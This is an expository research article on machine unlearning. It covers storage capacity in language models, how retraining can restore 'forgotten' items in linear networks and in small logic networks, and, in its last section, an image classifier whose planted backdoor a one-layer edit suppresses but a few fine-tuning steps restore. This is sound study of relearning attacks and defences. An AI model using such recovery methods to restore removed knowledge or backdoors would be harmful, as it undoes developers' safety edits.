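Parisi's network forgets because its weights have little storage capacity, which each new pattern has to share with the old ones. Whether further training would remove a fact from a language model in the same way depends on how much the model can store.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge language models store by training them on facts about invented people. A program gave each person random attributes, such as a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and turned these into short biographies in varied wording. The attributes can combine in about 2^47.6 ways, so each person amounts to 47.6 bits of information, apart from the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on up to 10 million people, and calculated from the models' errors how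 many bits they must have stored.

The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. No model in the main experiment exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. Removing all the MLP layers also made little difference with 1,000 exposures. These layers process each position in the text separately, and many researchers regard them as a transformer's main store of facts.

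Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens, the units of text that a model reads. Random data have no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. They measured memorization as the number of bits saved by using the model to compress the sequences. As the data grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity. Some of the gap between 2 and 3.6 may arise because Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model can use in new wording, while Morris and colleagues count memorization of the exact sequence.

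Theory also predicts that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) studied the linear associator W = Σ v kᵀ with random keys and values of d numbers each. It can store only about d pairs if it must return each value exactly. But a language model only has to choose the right answer from a fixed list, so some crosstalk is harmless as long as the output is closer to the correct value than to any other on the list. Nichani and colleagues proved that under this looser requirement the matrix, which has d² weights, can store nearly d² pairs if every key has a different answer. If many keys share an answer, the capacity of this simple sum may be as low as d, as Vivien Cabannes and colleagues had found earlier.

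They proved similar results for MLP layers and for a one-layer transformer, which can store facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights. They also proved that any design needs at least N log₂ M bits to store N facts without error when each fact has M equally likely answers. Most of these proofs set the weights by hand, and ordinary training might not find them. But *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that one-layer transformers trained by gradient descent can also come close to one fact per parameter under some conditions.

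### Why a small forget set need not be displaced

Suppose a developer wants to remove 1,000 facts from an 8-billion-parameter model, and each fact is 50 bits, about the size of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, the model can hold 16 billion bits, so the 50,000 bits to be removed fill about three millionths of its capacity. The share is below two millionths at 3.6 bits per parameter and about six millionths at 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, 10,000 new facts of the same size would take up another 31 millionths, so they could fit without using the space that the old facts occupy.

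Real models may have no empty space. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training data took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that data. Text compresses well, so the true mismatch is smaller. In their experiments with real text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they kept less about each passage and learned general patterns instead. Estimates of how much there is to know differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li think that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model, would cover English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters.

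But even in a full model, nothing directs new facts to the space that the forget set occupies. If new facts displaced old ones at random, removing nine tenths of the forget set would also remove about nine tenths of everything else. The developer would have to add at least 14 billion bits, or nearly 290 million new facts, and train on each many times. The losses would probably be uneven. Nichani and colleagues show that when some facts are much more common than others, the best use of a memory with too little space is to store the common ones. A forget set of rare facts would then be more likely to be overwritten, but so would every other rare fact in the model.

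### Damage without a shortage of space

The argument from capacity shows only that a model can store new material without losing an old fact. Training can still damage that fact long before the model is full. McAlister and colleagues trained Hopfield networks on one batch of patterns after another, using a learning rule that can store many more patterns than the Hebbian one. The later batches still wiped out the earlier ones.

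Storing a new value for one key can change the output for another. The fitted matrix from the previous section had weights (5, 8.75) and returned 10 for k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and 5 for k₂ = (1, 0). If training continues on k₂ alone, with a new value of 8, gradient descent changes the weights only in the direction of k₂. They become (8, 8.75), and the output for k₁ drifts from 10 to 11.8. The weights (8, 6.5) would store both associations, returning 8 for k₂ and 10 for k₁, but the second weight doesn't affect the output for k₂, so training on k₂ alone never changes it. Adding weights that neither key uses would not reduce the error, which equals the change in k₂'s value, 3, times the overlap between the keys, 0.6.

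The old association is now wrong, but it has not been removed. The second weight is still 8.75, whereas in a matrix trained only on k₂ it would be 0. Undoing the last change to the first weight would restore the answer of 10 exactly. This example has no equivalent of Parisi's clipping, which makes different histories end in the same weight.

Competition during learning can also reduce what a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. At 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Starting each useful passage with a special token cut the twentyfold loss to twofold without adding parameters. These models learned the facts and the junk together, so the experiment doesn't show what junk would do to facts that a model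 already knows. Ordinary fine-tuning can slowly erode such facts, and spare weights affect how many forgotten items return when someone retrains the model on the others. Neither effect can be determined from the number of bits a model can hold.

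## Retraining part of what a linear network forgot

Decades before anyone tried to remove data from a language model, researchers studying memory found that retraining a small network on some forgotten items can also bring back others. They had caused the forgetting by damaging the weights at random or by teaching the network something else. Their mathematics helps to interpret relearning tests because, in a linear network, it also covers deliberate changes to the weights.

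### The first experiments

Hinton and Sejnowski described the effect in 1986, and Hinton and Plaut analysed it in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). Their network had 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. They trained it until it recalled 100 associations perfectly, each linking one random 10-bit string to another. Then they trained it on only 5 new associations, which damaged its recall of the old ones. Finally, they retrained it on 50 of the old associations and tracked its error on the other 50. In the early passes, the error on the omitted 50 fell almost as fast as the error on the retrained 50. The same happened when they retrained only 10.

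The associations were random, so the retrained ones contained no information about the rest. Hinton and Plaut attribute the recovery to distributed storage. Learning the 5 new associations had changed weights that all 100 old ones relied on, and correcting the errors on a few old ones pushed those weights back towards their earlier values. They compare this to fixing pictures from an out-of-focus camera. Comparing a sharp and a blurred picture of the same scene shows how to undo the blur, and the same correction works on every other picture from that camera.

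Hinton and Plaut also calculated the size of the effect for a network without hidden neurons whose weights have been disturbed by random noise. If a small step of retraining on an association improves it by 1 unit, the same step on a different association improves it by 0.25 units. When 50 associations are retrained, one outside the set gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units, while one inside the set gains 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units. The ratio of the outside gain to the inside gain is 0.943, which agreed well with their simulations. For 10 retrained associations, the same formula gives 0.77.

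The value 0.25 depends on how the inputs are coded. Two random strings of 0s and 1s typically have a cosine of about 0.5, because both have many 1s in the same places. If the inputs are centred on zero, random strings are nearly at right angles, and the transfer from one association to another is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. But a larger network can hold more associations, and many small transfers add up, so if a fixed fraction of a full network's associations is retrained, the ratio at the start of retraining does not depend on the network's size.

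Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, asked whether the retraining needs to include any old material. They taught a network of the same size 100 associations, then disturbed it by training it on 5 new ones. They then trained it on a second set of 5, unrelated to any of the earlier ones. After one pass through this second set, recall of the original 100 had improved in 241 of 380 runs (63.4%). After the fifth pass, recall was still better than before the second set in fewer than half of the runs. When Harvey and Stone disturbed the weights with random noise instead, 248 of 380 runs (65.3%) improved after one pass, and most were still better after 50 passes. These counts don't show how much recall improved.

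Their explanation treats the weights as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. Damage moves the point from its old position to somewhere on a sphere centred on that position. Training on a new task then moves the point towards a distant target. The path first enters the sphere, bringing the point closer to its old position, unless the point lies on the part of the surface that faces the target. In a space with very many dimensions, that part is a tiny share of the surface.

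The observed effect was weaker than this argument predicts. Harvey and Stone attribute the gap to their simplifying assumptions, such as that training moves the weights in a straight line and that the target does not depend on where the weights start. They also report Hinton's suggestion that training on the new task might shrink the network's outputs. Smaller outputs can lower the squared error on the old task without restoring any memory, so a fall in error is weak evidence of recovery unless the network also gives the right answers again.

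### Two lines in a plane

The two weights of a linear network with two inputs and one output can be drawn as a point w in a plane. The network returns the value v for the key k when w·k = v, and the points that satisfy this equation form a straight line. A second association has its own line, and the network recalls both associations only at the point where the lines cross. If the keys have length one, the squared error on an association is the squared distance from w to that association's line.

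Random damage moves the point from where the two lines cross to somewhere on a circle around that crossing. Retraining on the second association then moves the point towards the second line, at a right angle to it. Unless the two lines are perpendicular, they cut the circle into two larger arcs and two smaller ones. The first small step of retraining also brings the point closer to the first line if it starts on a larger arc, but takes it further away if it starts on a smaller one. A random starting point is more likely to lie on a larger arc, so retraining one association is more likely to help the other than to harm it.

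For two lines in random directions, the first small step of retraining helps in 75% of cases. If retraining continues all the way to the second line, some of these gains turn into losses, and the proportion falls to 68%, the figure that *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) reports.

In the same picture, if c is the cosine between the two keys and the damage is equally likely in every direction, fully retraining one association removes, on average, a fraction c² of the error on the other. This fraction is Hinton and Plaut's 0.25 when the cosine is 0.5, and zero when the keys are perpendicular.

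### Free-lunch learning

Stone and Jupp gave the effect its name: free-lunch learning is the recovery of forgotten items that nobody retrained, caused by retraining other forgotten items. They studied a linear network with n inputs and one output, which therefore has n weights. It learns n₁ + n₂ random associations perfectly, where n₁ + n₂ is at most n. Noise in a random direction then disturbs the weights, and the network relearns only the n₂ associations. They proved four theorems:

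- Relearning the n₂ associations is more likely than not to reduce the total error on the other n₁.
- The expected recovery for each association left out is n₂/n, on a scale where its expected error before relearning is 1.
- If n₁ and n₂ are fixed fractions of n, the probability of an improvement approaches 1 as n grows.
- If the network learns n₂ new associations instead of relearning the old ones, the expected improvement is smaller, and it may be negative.

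Symmetry makes improvement more likely than not. The weights that recall all n₂ associations form a flat surface, and gradient descent moves the damaged weights to the nearest point on it. The mirror image of the damaged weights across this surface is an equally likely starting point, and retraining moves it to the same place. Stone and Jupp show that if retraining increases the error from one of these starting points, it reduces the error from the other by at least as much.

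The expected recovery is n₂/n because gradient descent changes the weights only along the retrained keys. These keys span n₂ of the n dimensions, so on average n₂/n of a random disturbance's squared length lies in their span. Relearning removes exactly that part, and the error on the other associations falls by the same share. In simulations with half of the associations relearned, the average recovery was about 0.5 with both 2 and 100 weights, but the results were much more consistent in the larger network. When the halves are equal, Stone and Jupp's lower bound on the probability of improvement is about 90% for 100 weights and 99% for 1,000.

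Spare weights reduce the recovery. If a network with 100 weights has learned 100 associations and relearns 90 of them, the expected recovery of each of the other 10 is 0.90. With 1,000 weights, it is only 0.09. Here n is the number of weights that feed one output, not the model's total number of parameters, because each output has its own set. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, relearning 100 associations would give an expected recovery of 100/4,096, or about 2.4%. This estimate assumes that the keys point in random directions. Hinton and Plaut's strings of 0s and 1s show how much more can transfer when keys overlap.

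Learning new associations also removes the part of the damage that lies along their keys, but it then adds error by moving the weights towards answers that the old network never gave. Unrelated training therefore helps only when it removes more error than it adds. Harvey and Stone's brief improvements are consistent with a benefit that comes early and an added error that grows.

A network can also improve on items it has never seen, if they follow the same regularities as the training data. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) calls this *generalization* and distinguishes it from *recovery*, which, unlike generalization, depends on the original learning. In its experiments, only networks with hidden neurons showed recovery without generalization. Stone and Jupp's theorems nevertheless establish recovery in a network with no hidden neurons, because they assume that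 all keys and answers are drawn independently, which leaves nothing to generalize. For unlearning, a comparison with the retrained reference makes the same distinction.

### Shrinking the weights reverses the effect

A year later, in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) changed only how the network forgets. Instead of adding noise, they multiplied every weight by the same factor r, such as 0.5. With this change, relearning some associations makes the others worse on average, and in large networks this happens with probability close to 1. Jupp stressed in the University of St Andrews' *Forgetting facts* that the different result comes from how the network forgets, since learning and relearning work as before.

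A simulated network had 100 inputs, 50 associations to relearn and 50 to leave out. Shrinking the weights caused an average error of (1 − r)² per association. Relearning the first 50 then added about (1 − r)² to the error on each of the other 50, roughly doubling it. With r = 0.5, the error rises from about 0.25 to about 0.50.

After shrinking, the network returns rd for an association whose answer is d, which is too small but still proportional to the right answer. Relearning the other associations changes the weights by an amount that depends only on their keys and answers. Since these are unrelated to d, the change adds a random amount to the output, which increases the squared error on average.

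The shrunken network still holds all its information. Each answer is half its original size, and doubling all the weights would restore every one exactly. Yet a relearning test would find no recovery and even some further loss, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the information was gone. Recovery in such a test is therefore evidence that information remains, but a lack of recovery is much weaker evidence that it is gone.

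Experiments have not settled which kind of forgetting human memory resembles. Stone and Jupp cite an experiment in which people learned a scrambled keyboard, forgot some of the letter positions, and recovered others after relearning a few. *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?* (Atkins, 2001) compares models that optimise their weights, which predict such gains, with models that only add to what they have stored, which predict losses. Its results broadly supported the additive models.

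### When the forgetting is deliberate

Unlearning methods neither add random noise nor shrink all the weights equally. They change the answers to chosen questions, often all in the same way, and try to leave other answers alone. Stone and Jupp's averages therefore do not apply, but their description of retraining does: in a linear network, gradient descent moves the weights to the nearest point that gives the desired answers. That is enough to calculate what happens after any change. (The formula and examples below follow from this fact and do not come from a published experiment. Stone and Jupp themselves warn that some nonlinear networks may behave differently.)

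Suppose someone retrains the network on only part of the forget set. Let the rows of the matrix X₁ be the keys of the items left out of retraining, and the rows of X₂ the keys of the retrained items. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors that unlearning caused on these two parts, meaning the network's answers after unlearning minus its original answers.

Retraining can change the weights only by a combination of the retrained keys, −X₂ᵀa, where a lists how much of each key to use. The retrained errors must vanish, so e₂ − X₂X₂ᵀa = 0. If no retrained key is a combination of the others, this gives a = (X₂X₂ᵀ)⁻¹e₂. The same weight change alters the answers to the remaining items by −X₁X₂ᵀa, so their error becomes

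e₁ − X₁X₂⁺e₂, where X₂⁺ = X₂ᵀ(X₂X₂ᵀ)⁻¹

The term X₁X₂⁺e₂ in effect predicts the errors on the remaining items from the errors on the retrained items and the overlaps between the keys. After random noise, it is the best possible prediction from those errors, so subtracting it reduces the remaining error on average. After shrinking, the errors on the two sets of items are unrelated, so subtracting the prediction increases the remaining error on average. How much a deliberate change can be reversed depends on whether its errors follow the overlaps between the keys.

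The fitted network from the earlier example shows this with one item retrained and one not. It returns 10 for k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and 5 for k₂ = (1, 0), and the cosine between the keys is 0.6. Retraining only k₂ therefore leaves an error of e₁ − 0.6e₂ on k₁. The table shows the resulting answers for k₁.

| Change made by unlearning | Answer to k₁ after unlearning | Answer to k₁ after retraining k₂ |
|---|---|---|
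| Both answers lowered by 4 | 6 | 8.4 |
| k₁ lowered by 4, k₂ unchanged | 6 | 6 |
| k₁ lowered by 4, k₂ raised by 4 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Both answers set to 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first three changes damage k₁ equally. Retraining k₂ then undoes 60% of the damage, undoes none of it, or adds to it, depending on what unlearning did to k₂. In the last row, retraining k₂ raises the answer for k₁ from 0 to 3. This is not recovery, because setting both answers to 0 had left both weights at 0, and the retrained reference, which never learned k₁, also returns 3.

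If the keys in one part are at right angles to those in the other, X₁X₂ᵀ is zero and the remaining error stays at e₁. Retraining on one part then recovers nothing in the other, however many items it includes and whatever the unlearning did. This holds even if unlearning only added 100 to every answer and subtracting 100 would restore them all. We could again infer nothing about what the weights contain from the failure of retraining.

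Keys in random directions are almost at right angles. Stone and Jupp's recovery of n₂/n comes entirely from the small overlaps that remain, because random noise in the weights produces errors that are correlated according to how much the keys overlap. If a developer changes each answer by its own amount, without regard to the overlaps, the errors don't have this correlation. Retraining some answers then adds a little error to the others on average, through the same overlaps, as it does after shrinking.

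### A shift that all the answers share

Suppose every key has a part in common with all the others, in addition to a part of its own at right angles to everything else. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, write such keys as

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) uᵢ

where μ is the shared direction, uᵢ is specific to item i, and both have length one. The strength α is then also the cosine between any two keys. Suppose also that unlearning shifts every answer by the same amount. Putting both assumptions into the formula gives the share of the shift that retraining n₂ items removes from all the others:

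n₂α / (1 + (n₂ − 1)α)

With α = 0.2 and 20 retrained items, this is 4/4.8, or about 83%. The result doesn't depend on the number of weights or the number of items left out, so the same 20 items would restore 80 others or 8,000 others equally well, as long as the network has enough weights to store them all.

| Items retrained | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
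| 5 | 0% | 5% | 21% | 56% |
| 20 | 0% | 17% | 51% | 83% |
| 100 | 0% | 50% | 84% | 96% |

Hinton and Plaut's ratio of 0.943 has the same form, with 50 items and 0.25 in place of α. It starts at that value and declines as retraining continues. With an equal shift, the errors on all the retrained items fall together, so the other items keep improving at 83% of the retrained items' rate until the end.

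For these keys, a uniform shift is much easier to reverse than random damage. Random noise has a component in every direction, and the 20 retrained keys capture on average only about 17% of the noise that affects another item. A deliberate change can therefore be easier to reverse than an accidental one, because it changes many answers in the same way.

The shared part also comes back quickly. Gradient descent removes an error faster when more of the retrained keys contribute to correcting it. With 20 keys and α = 0.2, it removes the shared part of their errors six times as fast as the parts that differ between items. By the time it has removed 90% of the shared error, it has removed only about 32% of the differences. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a linearised analysis of language models to reach a similar conclusion, that relearning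 quickly reverses changes along the directions that many items share.

Suppose a network with α = 0.2 stores 100 facts, half with the answer +1 for "yes" and half with −1 for "no". Any positive output counts as "yes". One developer adds 3 to every output, which gives 4 for the "yes" facts and 2 for the "no" facts. Another developer sets every output to 3. Both networks now answer "yes" to all 100 questions and score 50%, the same as guessing.

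Someone then retrains each network on the same 20 facts, ten of each kind. In the shifted network, the shift on the other 80 falls from 3 to 0.5, so their outputs become 1.5 and −0.5 and all 80 answers are right. Retraining on nine facts would have been enough to correct the rest. In the other network, the outputs for the remaining 80 all fall to 0.5, so it still answers "yes" to all of them and scores 50%. Its outputs no longer differ between the "yes" and "no" facts, and retraining on other facts cannot recreate the difference.

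The average error can therefore be misleading. In both networks, the outputs for the remaining facts fall by 2.5 and end up closer to their original values, but only the shifted network regains the individual answers. A relearning test should check whether the network recovers answers it could not have learned from the retrained items.

Whether language models meet these assumptions has to be tested. Palit and colleagues report that a shared shift of this kind in transformers hides old facts without erasing them. The shared part of the keys need not be a common topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that topical relevance is not the main driver of relearning in language models and points to similar sentence structure instead.

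### Retraining on retained or new data

People who fine-tune an unlearned model usually have none of the forgotten items to train on, but they may have some of the retain set. If unlearning left every answer on those retained items exactly as it was, then e₂ = 0 and the formula leaves e₁ unchanged. Because the network already gives the desired answers, the gradient is zero and the weights never move. In this model, retraining on those items therefore recovers nothing, even if their keys strongly resemble those of the forgotten items.

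A weight change leaves the retained answers intact only if it is orthogonal to every retained key. Such a change exists only if the retained keys do not span the whole input space. If the forgotten key is a linear combination of the retained keys, the retained answers determine its answer, so no weight change can alter it without altering at least one of them.

Simple methods do not meet this condition. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses gradient ascent in linear regression and shows that the unlearned model differs from the retrained one mainly on retained points whose keys are aligned with the forgotten key. In the two-key example, let k₁ be the item to forget and k₂ the item to retain. Gradient ascent moves the weights along k₁ until the answer to k₁ has fallen from 10 to 6. This also lowers the answer to k₂ from 5 to 2.6. Retraining on k₂ repairs that damage but also raises the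 answer to k₁ from 6 to 7.44, which reverses 36% of the unlearning. Retraining changed the weights because unlearning had left an error on k₂, and the size of that error depended on the overlap between the keys.

New data can have the same effect. In the yes-or-no example, the smallest weight change that adds 3 to all 100 outputs runs mostly along the shared direction μ, so it also adds about 2.88 to the output for any new key of the same form. Suppose someone then trains the network on 20 new facts, ten "yes" and ten "no", without including the old ones. Getting the new answers right requires reducing the shift, which removes 2.40 of the 3 from the old outputs. They become 1.60 and −0.40, so all 100 forgotten answers are right again.

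Protecting a retain set makes such a recovery harder. If the developer adds 3 to the 100 forgotten outputs while holding fixed 100 similar retained outputs, half "yes" and half "no", the weight change has to rely more on what is specific to each item. It therefore adds only 1.47 to the output for a new key. Training on the same 20 new facts removes 1.23 from the forgotten outputs, which stay positive, so the network still answers "yes" to every forgotten question.

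Retraining on 20 of the forgotten facts would still remove 83% of the shift from the rest, but it would also lower all the retained outputs by 2.5 and turn every "yes" among them into a "no". Keeping the retained answers would require training on both sets together, which would remove only 16% of the shift. The retained keys contain the same shared direction, so preserving their answers largely prevents retraining from changing the outputs along it. If the forgotten keys instead share a direction that the retained keys lack, such as one specific to a single subject, training on both sets together removes the full 83%.

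## Looking inside two edited networks: an erased logic rule and a hidden backdoor

In a linear network, a formula gives exactly what retraining will bring back. Networks with hidden neurons have no such formula, so researchers have to examine the weights or the activity of the hidden layers after unlearning. In two experiments from 2026, researchers did this on networks they had prepared themselves. They had planted a logic rule in one case and a backdoor in the other, so they knew what to look for.

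### Rules written in the weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks to evaluate logic formulas such as "(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or ...". Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true if at least one clause is true. One network had an input for each of 16 variables, 16 hidden neurons and one output. A hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron with a weight of 1 on both x₃ and x₁₁, and a bias of −1, outputs a positive number only when both variables are true.

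After training, the clause (x₃ and x₁₁) had positive weights on six neurons, one of which also served three other clauses. This is distributed storage, as in a Hopfield network, although training could have given each of the formula's eight clauses its own neuron. Variables from different clauses share fewer neurons, so they cause a weaker response when they are true together, and neurons with negative output weights help cancel it.

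In the neurons with positive output weights, variables in the same clause have almost identical weights. Adler and colleagues used this kind of regularity to read a formula from a trained network. They ignored the signs of the first-layer weights and matched each variable with the one whose weights were most similar. In networks that had learned their formula well, this recovered nearly every clause without running the network.

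### Three ways to erase a clause

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks of this type to test unlearning. Their formulas had four to eight clauses, each with four to eight variables, and the target was one or two of the clauses. They compared three methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on examples of the target clause, here for 70 steps.
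- The task-vector method first fine-tunes a copy of the network to strengthen the target clause. The task vector is the copy's weights minus the original weights, and subtracting it from the original moves the network in the opposite direction.
- Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of the old one, the teacher. The student starts from random weights and sees only examples without the target clause.

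The task-vector method resembles subtracting a pattern from a Hopfield network, but it is not exact, because the weight changes that would strengthen the clause now may differ from those the clause caused during the original training. The student comes closer to a retrained reference, although the teacher's graded answers could still carry traces of the target.

Kodama and colleagues tuned each method on one formula until the network never recognised the target clause and still recognised the others as often as possible. They then fine-tuned the edited networks for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the data, on the target clause, on the other clauses, or on all of them. The table gives the median number of epochs before a network again recognised 80% of the examples that satisfied the target clause. The medians include only runs that reached this level, and brackets show how many did when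 some runs did not. The last column gives the cosine distance between the old and new weights, for neurons with positive and negative output weights. A distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction, and 1 means they are at right angles.

| Variables | Method | Target clause | Other clauses | All clauses | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (46%) | 9 | 0.000, 0.002 |
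| Separate | Task vector | 10 | 14 (83%) | 10 | 0.004, 0.017 |
| Separate | Distillation | 17 | Never | Never | 1.013, 0.989 |
| Shared | Gradient ascent | 6 | 25 (83%) | 8 | 0.000, 0.001 |
| Shared | Task vector | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0.003, 0.007 |
| Shared | Distillation | 14 | 59 (6%) | Never | 0.971, 1.003 |

Gradient ascent and task vectors stopped the network from recognising the clause but barely changed the direction of its weights. In many runs, training on the other clauses then restored it, although none of that data taught it. The student almost never recovered the clause this way, so something left in the edited networks must have contributed.

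Recovery was more common when clauses shared variables. This fits the analysis of linear networks, where retraining one item changes another only if their keys overlap. Clauses with separate variables still share neurons. A neuron's bias and output weight affect every clause it helps compute, so training on one clause can strengthen another.

A distance of about 1 in the table doesn't show that the student lacks the clause, since two networks that start from different random weights could be that far apart even if both encode it. The student's failure to learn the target from all the clauses together is odd, because that data included the target. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the student's new encoding has little room for another clause. The student may also have failed because they fine-tuned it at a fiftieth of the learning rate used for distillation.

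The recovery times are also based only on correct "true" answers, so a network that had become more likely to answer "true" to everything would score well too. Kodama and colleagues measured false positives but do not report them for the recovery runs.

### Does recovery run back along the path of erasure?

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the recovery. The erasure might be so shallow that almost any small change to the weights undoes it, or fine-tuning might specifically reverse what the erasure did. To find out, they took the weights from one clause's variables to one neuron and compared two changes: d₀, the change between the original and the erased network, and d, the change during fine-tuning. They split d into a part parallel to d₀ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

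parallel fraction = ‖d∥‖ / ‖d‖

This equals the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two changes. The averages below were taken after fine-tuning on unrelated clauses. Control clauses are those nobody tried to erase, and the ranges cover both kinds of neuron.

| Erased by | Variables | Target clauses | Control clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Separate | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |
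| Task vector | Shared | 0.99 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | Separate | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | Shared | 0.98 | 0.77–0.83 |

Two random directions would have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.42 for a clause with four variables and 0.29 for one with eight. Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding and that random drift alone doesn't explain the recovery well.

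The figures rule out random drift, but they are weak evidence of reversal. Because the fraction has no sign, it would also be 1 if fine-tuning had pushed the weights further in the direction of erasure. The control clauses point to a deeper problem, which comes from gradient descent. It changes the weight from an input to a neuron in proportion to the input's value. In an example that satisfies a clause, all of the clause's variables are 1, so all its weights at a given neuron change by the same amount. If erasure lowers four weights by 0.3 each, the parallel fraction is 1 whether later training raises or lowers each of them by 0.1.

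Training on unrelated clauses has a similar effect. The examples contain extra true variables, and each of the target clause's variables appears among them about equally often. Their weights should therefore change by similar amounts, so the fraction should be close to 1 whether or not training restores anything.

The same reasoning may explain the one clear gap in the table. If a control clause shares a variable with the target, gradient ascent on the target changes that variable's weight more than the clause's other weights. Later training changes the weights more evenly, and the fraction falls.

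High figures for the control clauses are also consistent with reversal. If the erasure weakened every clause a little, repairing the others would also repair the target, just as retraining removes a shift that all the answers share. A better test would keep the sign of each change and check, across all the neurons, whether those that lost most in the erasure gained most in the recovery. For now, the recovery times and the contrast with the student are stronger evidence that the clause had survived.

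### Disabling a backdoor

An attacker plants a backdoor by stamping a trigger on some training images and changing their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier works normally unless an image contains the trigger, in which case it predicts the chosen class. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images classified this way.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted backdoors in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, by poisoning 450 of 45,000 training images with one of three triggers: a small white patch, a faint blended noise image, or a slight warp. They assumed the defender had found only 45 of the poisoned images, because defenders rarely find them all.

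Retraining from scratch without those 45 images doesn't remove the backdoor, because the network still learns the trigger from the other 405. An edited network that matched this retrained model would therefore keep the unwanted behaviour. The useful reference is a model trained without any of the 450 poisoned images.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a defence that edits a single layer. It compares the layer's activity on the known poisoned images with its activity on clean ones, and finds the few directions in which the two differ most, relative to the normal variation among clean images. It then removes those directions from the layer's activity. They used validation data to choose between editing a middle layer and the last one before the output. They compared this edit with a simplified version of SalUn, which selects the weights that matter most for the forget set and trains them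 on that set with random labels.

| Attack success (%) | Patch | Blended noise | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.6 | 99.9 | 77.1 |
| Retrained without the 45 known images | 94.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 |
| One-layer edit | 1.5 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| SalUn | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The edit mostly worked by the usual output tests. It lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.2 percentage points. In ten further settings, with other datasets, poisoning rates and a different network, it failed once, leaving an attack success rate of 44.5%.

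### What the hidden layers still held

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then ran two tests on the models. In the first, they froze the network and fitted a new output layer to its last hidden layer, using all the poisoned training data. In the second, they fine-tuned the whole network in steps of 128 images, 8 of which carried the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate in both tests. For the edited models, the results for the new output layer use the hidden layer after the edit.

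| Trigger | Model | New output layer | Before fine-tuning | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Edited, middle layer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 98 | 99 |
| Patch | SalUn | 95 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 91 |
| Patch | Never poisoned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Blended | Edited, last layer | 39 | 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended | SalUn | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| Blended | Never poisoned | 58 | 0 | 1 | 88 | 98 |
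| Warp | Edited, middle layer | 16 | 6 | 10 | 66 | 91 |
| Warp | SalUn | 80 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Warp | Never poisoned | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 49 |

The backdoor returned to the edited models within one to ten steps. The never-poisoned models are a baseline for how much of this is new learning. For blended noise, a never-poisoned model reaches 88% by the fifth step, so only the first step gives clear evidence that the trigger had survived. For the patch, the fifth step is the most informative, with the edited model at 98% and the never-poisoned model at 4%.

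Bhattacharjee and colleagues used new triggers of the same kinds to check whether the poisoned models were simply quick to learn any trigger. After one step, the new triggers worked on 1–6% of images in the edited models. In the model with the edited middle layer, a new patch worked on 6% of images by the fifth step, compared with 98% for the old patch. By the tenth step, however, the original poisoned model learned a new patch much faster than a clean model, so later comparisons are less reliable.

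The two tests often give different results. After the middle-layer edit, a new output layer detects almost no sign of the patch, with 3% attack success against 1% for a clean model, but five steps of fine-tuning restore the attack almost completely. When a new output layer is attached just before the edited layer, attack success is 81%, against 4% for a clean model. The attack returns because the earlier layers still produce the signal, which the edit had only blocked partway through the network.

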